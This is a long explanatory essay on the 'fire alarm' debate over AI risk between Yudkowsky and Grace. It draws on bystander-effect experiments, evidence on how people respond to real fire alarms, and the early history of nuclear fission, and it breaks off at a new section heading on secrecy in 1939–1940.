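# The fire alarm problem for AI risk: is there a moment when worry becomes socially acceptable?

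## The claim that AI will have no fire alarm, and the reply

In debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, a "fire alarm" is an event that would let people worry openly about the technology and act on that worry without looking foolish. The expression comes from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published on 13 October 2017 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on how to keep very capable AI systems safe. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay with his warning that people who wait for certainty will, at best, act too late to help much.

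Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky is among those who think AGI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Others think the danger is remote or the idea confused. The fire alarm problem is the separate question of whether, if the danger is real, there will be a moment when people can respond to it together. Yudkowsky said there would not be. Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, replied at length in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She argued that such moments hardly exist for any danger, including fires, and that people usually respond without them.

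### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from a psychology experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Most students who sat alone reported the smoke, but most groups of three did not. Yudkowsky attributes the difference to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately doubt what the group seems to believe, but each wrongly infers from the others' behaviour that they have no doubts.

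The same thing happens in a lecture that every student finds confusing. When the lecturer asks for questions, nobody raises a hand, because nobody wants to look slow. Each student sees no hands and concludes that the others have understood. If one student then says aloud that the last ten minutes made no sense, the mood in the room changes, although nobody has learned anything more about the subject. Everyone heard the remark and saw everyone else hear it, so the confusion is now common knowledge: everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Telling each student privately would not have the same effect, because each would know that the others were confused but not whether the person in the next seat knew it too.

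Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm has the same effect in a building as the outspoken student has in the lecture. He notes that an alarm is poor evidence of fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building at an alarm when there was an actual fire, and smoke from under a door should worry a person more. Yet people hesitate when they see the smoke and leave when they hear the alarm. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate longer at the alarm. Yudkowsky concludes that they hesitate because they fear being the only one to react, and that they mistake this fear for uncertainty about the danger. The alarm removes the fear because everyone hears it and knows that nobody will laugh at a person who leaves.

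Yudkowsky then turns to a view common in 2017, that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its safety. Somebody who holds this view is in effect planning to wait for a later event that will make it clear to everybody that the time has come. He objects that no such event will occur. There may well be warning signs, but people will always be able to argue about them, partly because of a selection effect. Researchers misjudge how much intelligence a task demands, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty researchers had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned a little about progress towards AGI and rather more about how far a machine could get at chess without general methods.

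Yudkowsky changed his expectations considerably after AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, because it seemed to him a product of more general techniques. But he could not prove that it was a ten-year warning to a sceptic, who could always answer that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought. He concluded that only a running AGI would settle the matter: "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period."

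Towards the end, Yudkowsky offers readers a test of their own motives. Someone who gives AGI an even chance of arriving within some number of years may feel that this is too uncertain to act on. He asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same odds and agrees that a certain policy is the right response. If the policy suddenly feels easy to carry out, uncertainty about the date was never the obstacle, because the odds have not changed. He adds that if such agreement ever came about, the problem would no longer be neglected, and anyone who had waited for agreement would be late.

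### Two claims joined together

Yudkowsky argues that no sign short of AGI itself will show that AGI is near, and that no event will make it socially safe to worry about AGI and act. He infers the second claim directly from the first. Because the signs will be open to dispute, he argues, they will never produce common knowledge that action is due.

That step is weaker than it looks, because by his own account a fire alarm is weak and debatable evidence of fire, yet it still makes leaving acceptable. A debatable event might likewise make worry about AI acceptable, provided people had agreed beforehand what the event would mean. Clear evidence can also exist without making worry acceptable. For example, engineers at a leading laboratory might see plainly that they were months from success while everybody outside still laughed at the idea.

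Yudkowsky accepts that attitudes can shift, but he denies that a shift will correspond to the real danger or ever be complete enough for people to act without nervousness. He lists developments that had already widened what respectable people could say about AI: the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Elon Musk's tweets about it, and the support of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. None of these was evidence of when AGI would arrive. He also thinks a general panic is possible, but expects that a Hollywood film would set it off and that it would focus on some trivial danger.

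Later experience fits the claim about evidence better than the claim about acceptability. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, lists feats that people had once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human one), making art and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these, but this has not led to wide agreement that AGI was close, which fits the claim about evidence. The explainer also notes that some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial fire alarm, because public awareness and attention to AI safety both rose after it. This counts against the claim about acceptability, though how much depends on who became willing to worry, and about what.

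### What each of his examples supports

Most of Yudkowsky's examples concern evidence. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Great Aviation Quotes, a collection of sayings about flight, traces the story to Wilbur's speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, so the story rests on his own recollection seven years after the remark. Yudkowsky also cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who produced a nuclear chain reaction three years after doubting that one was possible.

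Yudkowsky argues that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty, so a confident forecast of a distant date carries little information. He does not infer that "fifty years" really means two. His examples show that even the people closest to an invention can fail to see it coming, but not how often this happens, because he chose cases in which the forecasts had failed.

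The argument from peak knowledge extends the point to everyone else. A technology arrives when the people with the best ideas and the most information can build it, but most researchers judge how far off it is by what they themselves know how to do. An average researcher's feeling that AGI is very hard therefore reveals little about how far the leading project has got, especially if that project keeps its progress secret. Tools also improve. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a single graduate student of 2017 could, in a week, match the whole field's achievements with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. These points concern evidence, but they also give some support to the claim about acceptability, because average researchers are the people whose disapproval a worried colleague has to face.

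The story of the conference panel bears on both claims. Several famous AI researchers had been agreeing on stage that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, asked them to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs then got 50 or 60 per cent right, and the panellist felt confident that they would not reach 80 or 90 within two years. A paper soon afterwards reported up to 70 per cent, which did not disprove the forecast but made it less secure.

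Yudkowsky takes the silence to mean that the panellists had no working model of progress even two years ahead, and that they had talked about distant dates because sober scientists are expected to. If he is right, their dates were weak evidence, and social pressure was influencing what leading researchers said. But this is a single anecdote about unnamed people, told by the man who asked the question, and experts may hesitate over an unexpected question for many reasons.

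Yudkowsky had firmer evidence in a survey that Grace herself had published with colleagues in 2017, covering 352 researchers who had presented work at two machine-learning conferences. Asked when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, they gave an even chance of this happening within 121 years. A random subset answered a nearly identical question about every *task*, and their figure was 44 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to people making estimates they are in no position to make. Part of it may instead come from the order of the questions. Respondents who got the occupations question had first estimated dates for several particular jobs, ending with one they thought would take especially long to automate. To be consistent, they may then have put "all occupations" even later.

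Russell's comparison with aliens supports neither claim. Russell observes that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. A version of the comparison was in print by 2014. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article for the *Independent* by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, imagined humanity answering a message from aliens announcing their arrival with a promise to leave the lights on. TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts that in Russell's 2019 book, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and receive an out-of-office reply.

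The comparison is meant to show that people shouldn't put off preparing just because the date is distant. This would hold even if an unmistakable alarm were sure to sound ten years before AGI, because ten years might be too short. The comparison also assumes that something dangerous is coming, which many of Yudkowsky's opponents disputed. Yudkowsky also argues for a "law of continued failure", under which institutions that mishandled early signs will mishandle later ones. That argument is more about how well people respond than when they respond.

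The essay also contains forecasts that can be checked against events. Yudkowsky expected that very late in AGI's development, it might become acceptable to say that AGI was fifteen years off, or even ten. He expected people to keep disagreeing openly until the end, and prestigious heads of AI research groups to still be publishing articles calling it foolish to worry about extinction when only the last piece of AGI was missing.

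### Grace's rival picture

Grace forcefully agrees with about half of the essay. She tentatively grants what she calls the fear shame hypothesis, that people take fewer precautions because they expect others to judge them for looking afraid. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but disagrees that people are waiting for one or need one. She thinks they are more likely waiting for "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", together with a few brave people who speak early and put up with the embarrassment. In her view, social pressure slows this process but does not stop it.

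She describes people in a room with a faint smell of burning. One asks, in a mildly curious tone, whether anyone else can smell something. A second sniffs and wonders if it is smoke. A third gets up to look, and a fourth mentions the dry grass next door. With each remark, the speaker tests how much concern the others will accept, and if they respond well, the next person can show a little more.

Grace adds two incidents from her own life, from around the time Yudkowsky's essay came out. At three one morning, her boyfriend woke and came to ask whether she could smell smoke. She could, had already checked the house, and had found people on Twitter who smelled it too, so the fire was probably large and far away. He went back to bed. Another time, she was standing with colleagues in the central square of a foreign city when they heard a very loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about it and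 changed the subject, while she, still worried, furtively looked into it on her phone.

The night-time exchange fits Grace's view well, because two people shared a concern without embarrassment and evidence settled it. The scene in the square fits Yudkowsky's view at least as well. Grace thinks the jokes about bombs were a test, and she guesses that one serious reply, which nobody gave, might have tipped the group towards fear.

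In larger groups, Grace suggests, each person who walks out stakes their reputation on the fire being real and makes it easier for the next to follow. This is a threshold cascade, in which each person acts once enough others have acted, so a small change can move the whole group or nobody. If no one is prepared to be the second to leave, the first stands outside alone, and an observer would see the paralysis Yudkowsky describes. If the cascade does start, those outside become a camp with its own loyalties. Expressing worry then marks a person as a member of a side more than as a coward, which Grace thinks has happened with climate change.

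She also holds that the help people need comes in degrees. Somebody who says "it seems to me that AI is scary" opens their own judgment to criticism. Pointing to a striking program is easier, as is citing a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5 per cent. Such evidence can help without everyone knowing the same thing at the same moment.

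Their practical advice also differs. Yudkowsky tells people that the feeling of uncertainty will never lift, so they should act despite it. Grace tells them to read the evidence as it comes, correct for a bias towards calm, and choose their own point at which to act. She thinks the lack of an alarm doesn't give someone who honestly believes the danger is small a reason to rush into action. Yet in a footnote she says she is more worried about AI than most people, and suspects that the moment for coordinated action will come too late. The two are therefore closer on AI than their essays suggest, since a slow response may have the same result as no response if AGI arrives quickly.

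The rarity of fire alarm moments does not refute Yudkowsky, because people may handle dangers without alarms badly. Grace also needs to show that societies manage tolerably well without alarms. Her support for this is a short list of cases: climate change, the ozone hole, recombinant DNA, COVID-19, nuclear weapons and AI. She is frank that this support is thin. Her entry on ozone rests on a quick look at Wikipedia, and she writes that she does not know enough about nuclear weapons.

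### Fire alarm moments and warning shots

That list is hard to check because the literature uses its terms inconsistently. *Warning shot*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines a "warning shot" as a global catastrophe that raises concern about still worse ones, but notes that people use both "warning shot" and "fire alarm" for any event that increases concern. *What is a "warning shot"?*, another explainer from AISafety.info, describes a broad usage that covers anything worrying that an AI causes. Some writers leave out the social psychology and use "fire alarm" to mean only a sign that AGI is close.

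In the dispute between Yudkowsky and Grace, a fire alarm moment is an event with a clear date after which people know they can worry about a danger and act on it without embarrassment, and know that others know this too. A warning shot is an event that causes or nearly causes harm and so shows that a danger is real, whether or not it makes worry acceptable. Political scientists use a third term, "focusing event", for a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem on the political agenda. The same accident may fit all three definitions or only some of them.

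AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) gives cases that show the difference. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 was clearly a warning shot, since it did harm too small to measure. It is a doubtful fire alarm moment, because American safety rules were already tightening and utilities had cancelled many planned reactors. Public opinion can also shift a lot after an event that provides little evidence about the danger in question. Dolly, the sheep that Scottish scientists cloned, became public in 1997 and hurt nobody. AI Impacts lists her among the events behind a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified organisms between 1996 and 1999, but rates her relevance to that issue as low.

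Even an AI incident that causes harm may not change people's minds. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* says that an incident would do so only if it surprised the observer, people blamed AI for it, and it turned them against further development instead of making them keener on it. A comment on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics said that a run of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. The figures are second-hand and record how the sceptics expected to react, but they suggest that a disaster may not persuade everyone.

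In AI policy, danger thresholds serve as a deliberately constructed fire alarm. A danger threshold is a measurable level of AI capability or risk at which a developer or government has said in advance that it will act. People try to agree on what the signal means before it occurs.

### Five questions for the historical cases

Grace's cases, and the AI incidents that came after her essay, can be put to the same five questions.

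| Question | Evidence that can answer it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a datable event? | Polls and press coverage from shortly before and shortly after | In hindsight people pick one event out of a gradual change |
| Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Polls that separate groups; testimony from insiders; the tone of press coverage | A change among specialists can pass for a change in the whole society |
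| Did people know that others agreed? | Polls that ask what respondents think others believe; testimony about what people dared to say | Agreement in a poll does not show that people were aware of it |
| Did they agree on what to do? | Votes, treaties and the public arguments around them | People can share an alarm and want opposite remedies |
| How much had been done before? | Dates of laws, research programmes and safety rules | A law that follows an event may have been years in preparation |

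The hardest question to answer is whether people knew that others were worried, and that question defines a fire alarm moment. Pollsters often ask people whether they are worried but seldom ask whether they think their neighbours are. For older cases, the best substitute is testimony from people who kept quiet and later explained why, though they may make their motives sound better than they were.

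Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace expects many fire alarm moments, so a run of cases without one would not show which of them is right. A clear example would count against Grace's view that such moments hardly occur, but it would not affect Yudkowsky's claim about AGI. A better test is how much people did before any such event, or without one. If governments and scientists did a good deal while the evidence was still open to dispute, Grace is right about how societies work, at least for dangers of that kind. If they did little until they could see the harm, the slow escalation she describes is little reassurance about a danger that may leave no time to learn from the harm.

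## The smoke-filled room and how people respond to real alarms

Yudkowsky takes two ideas from fires. The first is that people in a group hesitate at signs of danger because they fear looking foolish, and the second is that an alarm bell frees them from this fear. The smoke experiment is good evidence that groups hesitate, but weaker evidence that fear of looking foolish is the reason. It had no alarm bell, so it did not test the second idea.

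### What happened in the room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) tested whether the presence of other people makes someone less likely to report a possible emergency. They let smoke into the room through a wall vent a few minutes after students had begun a questionnaire, and ended the trial when somebody reported the smoke, or after six minutes if nobody did.

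| Who was in the room | Number tested | Reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 students | 18 students (75%) |
| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 students | 1 student (10%) |
| Three students, none of them an actor | 8 groups (24 students) | 3 groups (38%) |

The typical student who was alone in the room reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it. Of the 24 students in groups of three, only one reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and two more did before the trial ended. In the other five groups, the students stayed where they were, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

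Groups should have done better than individuals, because it takes only one person to report a fire. If each of the three students had independently had the same 75 per cent chance of reporting as a student alone, the chance that all three would fail to report would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6 per cent. About 98 per cent of groups should therefore have reported the smoke, but only 38 per cent did. That is the rate one would expect if each member had only about a 15 per cent chance of reporting, a fifth of the rate for students alone. For a group of three to match one person, each member would have needed a chance of about 37 per cent.

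The samples are small. One more group reporting would have raised the group rate from 38 to 50 per cent, and the figure for students sitting with actors depends on a single person. But the gap between 98 and 38 per cent is far too wide to be due to chance. The implied 15 per cent for students sitting together is also close to the 10 per cent for students beside actors, so the students unintentionally held one another back almost as much as actors who had been told to look unconcerned.

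### Why the groups stayed

Afterwards, Latané and Darley asked the students who had not reported the smoke what they had thought it was. All of them said they had decided it was not a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and several thought it was smog. Two students from different groups thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room.

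Latané and Darley's preferred explanation is that a student who sees two others calmly carry on writing concludes that the smoke is probably harmless. Under the fear shame hypothesis, the student suspects a fire but does not want to look frightened. The two explanations are easy to confuse because a student who hides their fear also looks calm to the others, who may then conclude that there is no danger. But they suggest different remedies, since people who sincerely believe there is no fire need better evidence, while people who suspect one and feel embarrassed need something that makes it acceptable to leave.

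The students' accounts support the first explanation, but they are unreliable, because the students denied that the others had influenced them and the results show a large influence. Grace points out that someone who half wants to avoid looking scared might well settle on "steam" and believe it. She also describes a filmed rerun of the experiment, in which some of the people who stay put do not look relaxed. One woman says that she was watching for the slightest reaction from somebody else and "kind of needed prodding". She might have wanted information or permission, and may not have known which.

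A third explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because somebody else could. Darley and Latané tested this in another experiment, also published in 1968. Each student sat alone in a room and talked with other students over an intercom. One of these other students, who was actually a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent when they believed one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent when they believed four others were. FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open psychology textbook, adds that the sex of the other listeners did not significantly affect how fast people reacted, and that the students' personalities and backgrounds had little effect.

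In the seizure experiment, the students and the other listeners could not see each other. The students had no calm faces to read and no need to hide their fear, yet believing that others were present still held them back. So people can do less in groups even without fear shame. Fear shame may still have been a cause in the smoke-filled room, where people could see each other. Diffusion of responsibility is a less natural explanation there, because each student was breathing the smoke even if someone else could report it. Grace is uncomfortable with having two theories for two such similar results, but groups may fail to act for more than one reason.

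Yudkowsky was more careful about motives in an earlier essay, *Bystander Apathy*. He warned against treating bystanders as people who coldly calculate how to avoid public censure. He also noted that people sometimes take responsibility when they realise that nobody else present knows enough about the bystander effect to be likely to act.

### Fear, or standing out?

Grace feels fear shame herself, and at first she counts this as evidence for the hypothesis. She finds it embarrassing to wear a heavy-duty respirator where nobody else has one, even when wearing it has no other downside. But then she notices that many actions unrelated to fear are hard in the same way. A friend tells her that going without a mask among people who are wearing them feels much like wearing an oversized one. She expects she would also find it hard to leave a room full of people doing a questionnaire if hundred-dollar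 bills were falling past the window. At school, she once sat horrified at herself for probably tens of minutes, unable to get up and tell a teacher that other pupils were sticking needles into people's legs.

These examples point to a fourth explanation, that people are reluctant to stand out from those around them. If fear shame, the dislike of looking afraid, is the main pressure, company should always make people less cautious. A reluctance to stand out should instead pull them towards whatever most others are doing, which may be taking precautions. When Grace asked her Twitter followers which pressure they felt more often, most said fear of being judged for taking a precaution, but a fair number said fear of being judged for not taking one. A poll of one person's followers is weak evidence, but it suggests that social pressure can push people towards caution as well as away from it.

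A general reluctance to stand out mainly hinders the first people who speak up about AI risk. Once enough respected people are worried, the same reluctance makes it awkward not to be worried. Grace mentions Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often agreed with a group of actors who gave an obviously wrong answer. When one of the actors gave the right answer, the subject gave it too and then behaved warmly towards that actor. Grace guesses that one such ally is often enough to make a big difference, and an ally is much easier to find than an alarm that everybody hears.

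Grace also asks whether the groups made a mistake. The smoke was harmless, so the people who ignored it were right. Three people may judge an ambiguous sign better than one, and people on their own may be too jumpy. Latané and Darley considered a version of this idea, that company makes people braver, but rejected it because people in groups seemed to interpret the smoke differently rather than tolerate more danger. Pooling judgments also works only if people share what they think. Three students who silently copy one another's calm have little more information than one. The experiment cannot show how groups would behave in a real fire, because experimenters cannot put people in one.

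### How the finding has held up

Later research confirms that people are less likely to act when others are present, though the effect is smaller than the smoke experiment suggests. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others lowered helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which they suggest is because people recognise these faster and more clearly. It was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants than when they were actors told to do nothing.

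Clear danger therefore seems to overcome much of the inhibition. The smoke in the experiment was close to the worst case for getting people to respond, because it might have been steam and nobody was visibly hurt. For most of its history, the case for worrying about AI has been closer to that smoke than to a visible emergency.

Most of these studies measure whether a given individual helps, but a victim needs to know whether anyone will. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined this using surveillance footage of 219 street conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. Camera operators had been told to record every conflict they saw, from heated arguments to serious violence. Bystanders counted as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict, for example by stepping between the people fighting, pulling an aggressor away or consoling a victim.

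At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by about 1.1. The three cities did not differ detectably, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

The footage is consistent with the bystander effect. If about a quarter of the people present act, most do nothing, but a crowd of 16 will usually include someone who helps. In the smoke-filled room, individual willingness fell so far that groups of three were less likely to report the smoke than one person alone, whereas larger crowds on the street were more likely to produce a helper. One likely reason for the difference is that a fight is hard to mistake for anything else, and bystanders can see one another stepping in. But Philpot and colleagues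 did not assign people to crowds at random, so the conflicts that drew larger crowds may have differed in other ways.

Grace expects people to escalate their concern together, and the street footage fits her view better than the smoke experiment does. It shows that strangers often act in public without any signal that acting is acceptable. But the street conflicts lasted about three minutes on average, and people could see them happening without specialist knowledge. Those features seem to have made intervention easy, and a danger that most people cannot see for themselves lacks them.

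### What people do when the bell rings

Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment in which an alarm rings while the smoke comes in. A person who is alone jumps up to investigate, but people sitting with actors stay in their seats. If fire alarms worked as Yudkowsky describes, the alarm should have got them moving too.

This damages Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because the subject in the film can see that everyone else has heard the alarm and is ignoring it. Their behaviour is strong evidence that the alarm does not make leaving acceptable in that room. A fair test would compare groups of ordinary people with and without a bell. The film does show that a bell alone is not enough to make someone leave a room full of calm people.

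A second film that Grace describes comes closer to that test. People hear an alarm, with no smoke, and wait where they are, though many grow more and more nervous. Several say afterwards that they assumed somebody would lead them out if it mattered. They leave at once when a person in a vest tells them to.

Grace also collected posts from Twitter, most of them from a single month in 2021, in which people described others ignoring alarms at an airport, in a hospital and on a university campus. In one post, an employee interrupted a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal to tell the men in it to leave because the alarm was ringing, and they hesitated. These stories show that people sometimes ignore alarms but not how often, since people rarely post about orderly evacuations. Some of the alarms were probably drills, or had rung so often that people had good reason to ignore them.

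In 1979, a fire at the Woolworths store in Manchester killed ten people, all of whom had been in the restaurant. According to accounts that Grace found, some diners hoped to finish their meals and others had to be dragged out. The first film suggests that the victims were unwilling to leave before paying. If so, they died because they kept following the ordinary rules of a restaurant during a fire.

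Grace is unsure how well the evidence supports this explanation. According to one source, the alarm rang for four minutes, but it may have started too late to help. The same source reports that the bodies were close to the fire escape, which suggests that the victims did eventually try to get out. They may have delayed out of politeness, or the smoke may have reached them before they had any clear warning. The deaths are consistent with the idea that people keep behaving normally in an emergency, but they do not show that fear of embarrassment killed anyone.

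### How an alarm might work

According to Yudkowsky, when people do leave at a fire alarm, it is because the alarm creates common knowledge. Grace asks what they would all know. It can hardly be that there is a fire, since most alarms are false. It might be that there is a small chance of fire. In theory, people could leave over a 1 per cent risk that everyone openly recognises, yet stay when they privately estimate the risk at 5 per cent, because they fear what others would think. But few people have any idea what chance of fire an alarm implies, so they can hardly have common knowledge of it.

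A more promising version is that everybody knows an alarm means it is time to leave, so nobody has to judge how large the risk is, which others might judge them for. Grace objects that people know that sometimes nobody leaves when an alarm sounds, so a listener can't be sure that others see it this way. But the listener doesn't need to be sure. Drivers rely on red lights although they know that some people run them, and an alarm could make leaving acceptable as long as each person is fairly confident that the others will leave too. That confidence is reasonable in a school that holds regular drills, but it may not be in a house full of friends, and Grace expects that she would look silly standing on the pavement alone.

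Her objection to the other half of the story is stronger. If smoke fails to move people because each person is unsure whether the others have noticed it, then someone who quietly walks out has little to fear. People who haven't noticed the smoke won't connect the departure with fire, and those who have will understand. Leaving is still awkward because others may have seen the same smoke and thought nothing of it. The disagreement is over what the smoke means, and a bell can settle that only if people have agreed beforehand what the bell means.

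An alarm can also help because it is impersonal. When Grace smells smoke and gets up to look for a fire, people often think she is being foolish, but when an alarm has gone off, she can point to it. She compares this to a manager who buys from IBM because nobody will blame the manager's judgment if things go wrong.

Grace thinks authority plays a large role in getting people to respond to fire alarms. She has mostly seen people leave when alarms sound in schools and student residences, where staying inside would mean a quarrel with the university police or the fire brigade. People can then leave without seeming afraid, because they are only doing as they are told. The effect of the person in the vest fits this explanation. The officials are usually following a rule that someone wrote calmly, long before any fire. Grace concludes that if people are likely to underreact in the moment, somebody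 should decide in advance and from a distance what they must do.

People can similarly commit in advance to leaving. Somebody who says "I'm not worried about this smoke, but I'll go if the alarm rings" has a reason to leave later even if they aren't frightened then. Grace doubts that this explains much about real fires, though she thinks people often approach AI this way. The noise of the alarm also gives even the least frightened person a reason to go, but people can stop connecting it with fire if it rings too often. Grace once fled an Oxford residence so many times in quick succession that by the end she was hardly thinking about fire.

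Her own best guess is that alarms mostly alert people who don't yet know about a fire because they are asleep or in another part of the building. The stories she found of people saved by alarms were all of this kind. She concedes that people whom an alarm freed from embarrassed inaction would have less of a story to tell, and she vaguely remembers data in which most people who died in fires were awake. If her guess is right, Yudkowsky's comparison between an alarm and smoke under the door is misleading, because an alarm may well be weaker evidence than visible smoke but is the only evidence available to someone asleep upstairs.

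### How much of the metaphor survives

The experiments support the smoke-filled room part of the metaphor. When a sign of danger is ambiguous, people can hold one another back so much that a group responds worse than one person alone. Embarrassment about showing fear is a plausible cause, but the experiments do not separate it from other possible causes.

The claim about the bell itself has weaker support. The evidence about real alarms is mostly films and anecdotes, in which a bell alone often fails to get people to leave, while a person with authority succeeds. Where alarms do work reliably, people have usually agreed beforehand what the sound means, practised the response and given somebody the job of enforcing it. Grace suggests that if people had found fire alarms in nature, just as sensitive to fire as the ones we have, nobody would run outside so fast when one went off.

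Yudkowsky was looking for a development in AI that would serve as a fire alarm, and he was probably right that a technical advance, like a bell, would not be enough on its own. Grace thinks that news of Stephen Hawking's concern about AI was arguably closer to a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because a respected person had taken responsibility for judging that there was danger. A rule requiring a laboratory to stop at a danger threshold would be closer still, since its staff could stop without looking afraid.

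Such a rule might still be triggered by the wrong things. Burnt toast sets off alarms in student residences, and people leave whether or not there is a fire because someone with authority requires it. An alarm for AI would have the same weakness unless the people who built it could measure the danger, and it would also need somebody with the power to make people act on it.

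## Nuclear weapons: Hiroshima and the decades around it

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 is the strongest candidate for a fire alarm moment in the historical cases. Grace calls it a fairly natural moment for everyone in the world to take the risk seriously together. A few physicists had already been worrying about such a weapon for years, and their colleagues' treatment of them shows the social penalty for worrying before the bomb existed.

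### Szilard's early warning

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Nazi Germany to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If one neutron could make an atom's nucleus release two more, those two could release four, and the number would pass a million after twenty steps. The energy might drive a power station or a bomb. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard also wanted physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to show dangerous results only to one another. In 1935 Szilard predicted that action would "appear to many people premature" until it was too late to act, which is much the same as Yudkowsky's complaint about AI.

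Szilard's colleagues ignored him because they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money, disliked secrecy in science, and thought, correctly, that his chain reaction would not work. The historian Alex Wellerstein examined the patent and found that Szilard knew of no element that behaved as his scheme required. In one of the patent's examples, carbon and beryllium passed particles back and forth without multiplying them, and the process needed a double neutron that nobody had detected. Wellerstein thinks a physicist of the time could reasonably have taken Szilard for something of a crank.

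Szilard lost faith in the idea too. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn's laboratory in Germany had split the uranium nucleus with neutrons. Fission was the reaction he had been missing, and he reinstated the patent. Grace studied his efforts in a 72-page report for MIRI. According to *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her conclusions, Szilard made several important predictions that came true, but his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military.

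Yudkowsky uses another remark from 1933 to show how badly experts predict what is coming. He writes that Ernest Rutherford called net energy from atomic fission "moonshine". Rutherford cannot have meant fission, which nobody discovered for another five years. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* points out that he also limited his claim to the means and knowledge of the day, and within those limits he was right.

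### What Fermi said in 1939

Yudkowsky writes that in 1939, in the weeks after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi voiced 90 per cent confidence that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction.

The 10 per cent figure comes from Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Fermi to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

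Yudkowsky's 90 per cent is therefore Fermi's 10 per cent subtracted from a hundred, and it makes an offhand answer sound like a considered forecast. Fermi was guessing at something nobody had measured, and he set up an experiment to measure it. On 24 February, a few weeks after the "Nuts!" conversation, a science news service quoted him as saying that the possibility of a chain reaction was certainly present. By mid-March he and Szilard had both detected the neutrons. The 10 per cent figure rests on the memory of Szilard, who disagreed with Fermi and told the story long afterwards.

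*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a later retelling on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer to the source and gives the figure as 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that useful energy from fission was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but he admits he did not keep the citation.

The episode is weak evidence that experts cannot see a breakthrough coming, because Fermi took the possibility seriously enough to test it and had the crucial measurement within about two months. It is better evidence of how scientists think they should behave when they are unsure. Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Rabi's reply shows that a person could accept Fermi's estimate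 and still side with Szilard.

### Why secrecy failed in 1939 and succeeded in 1940

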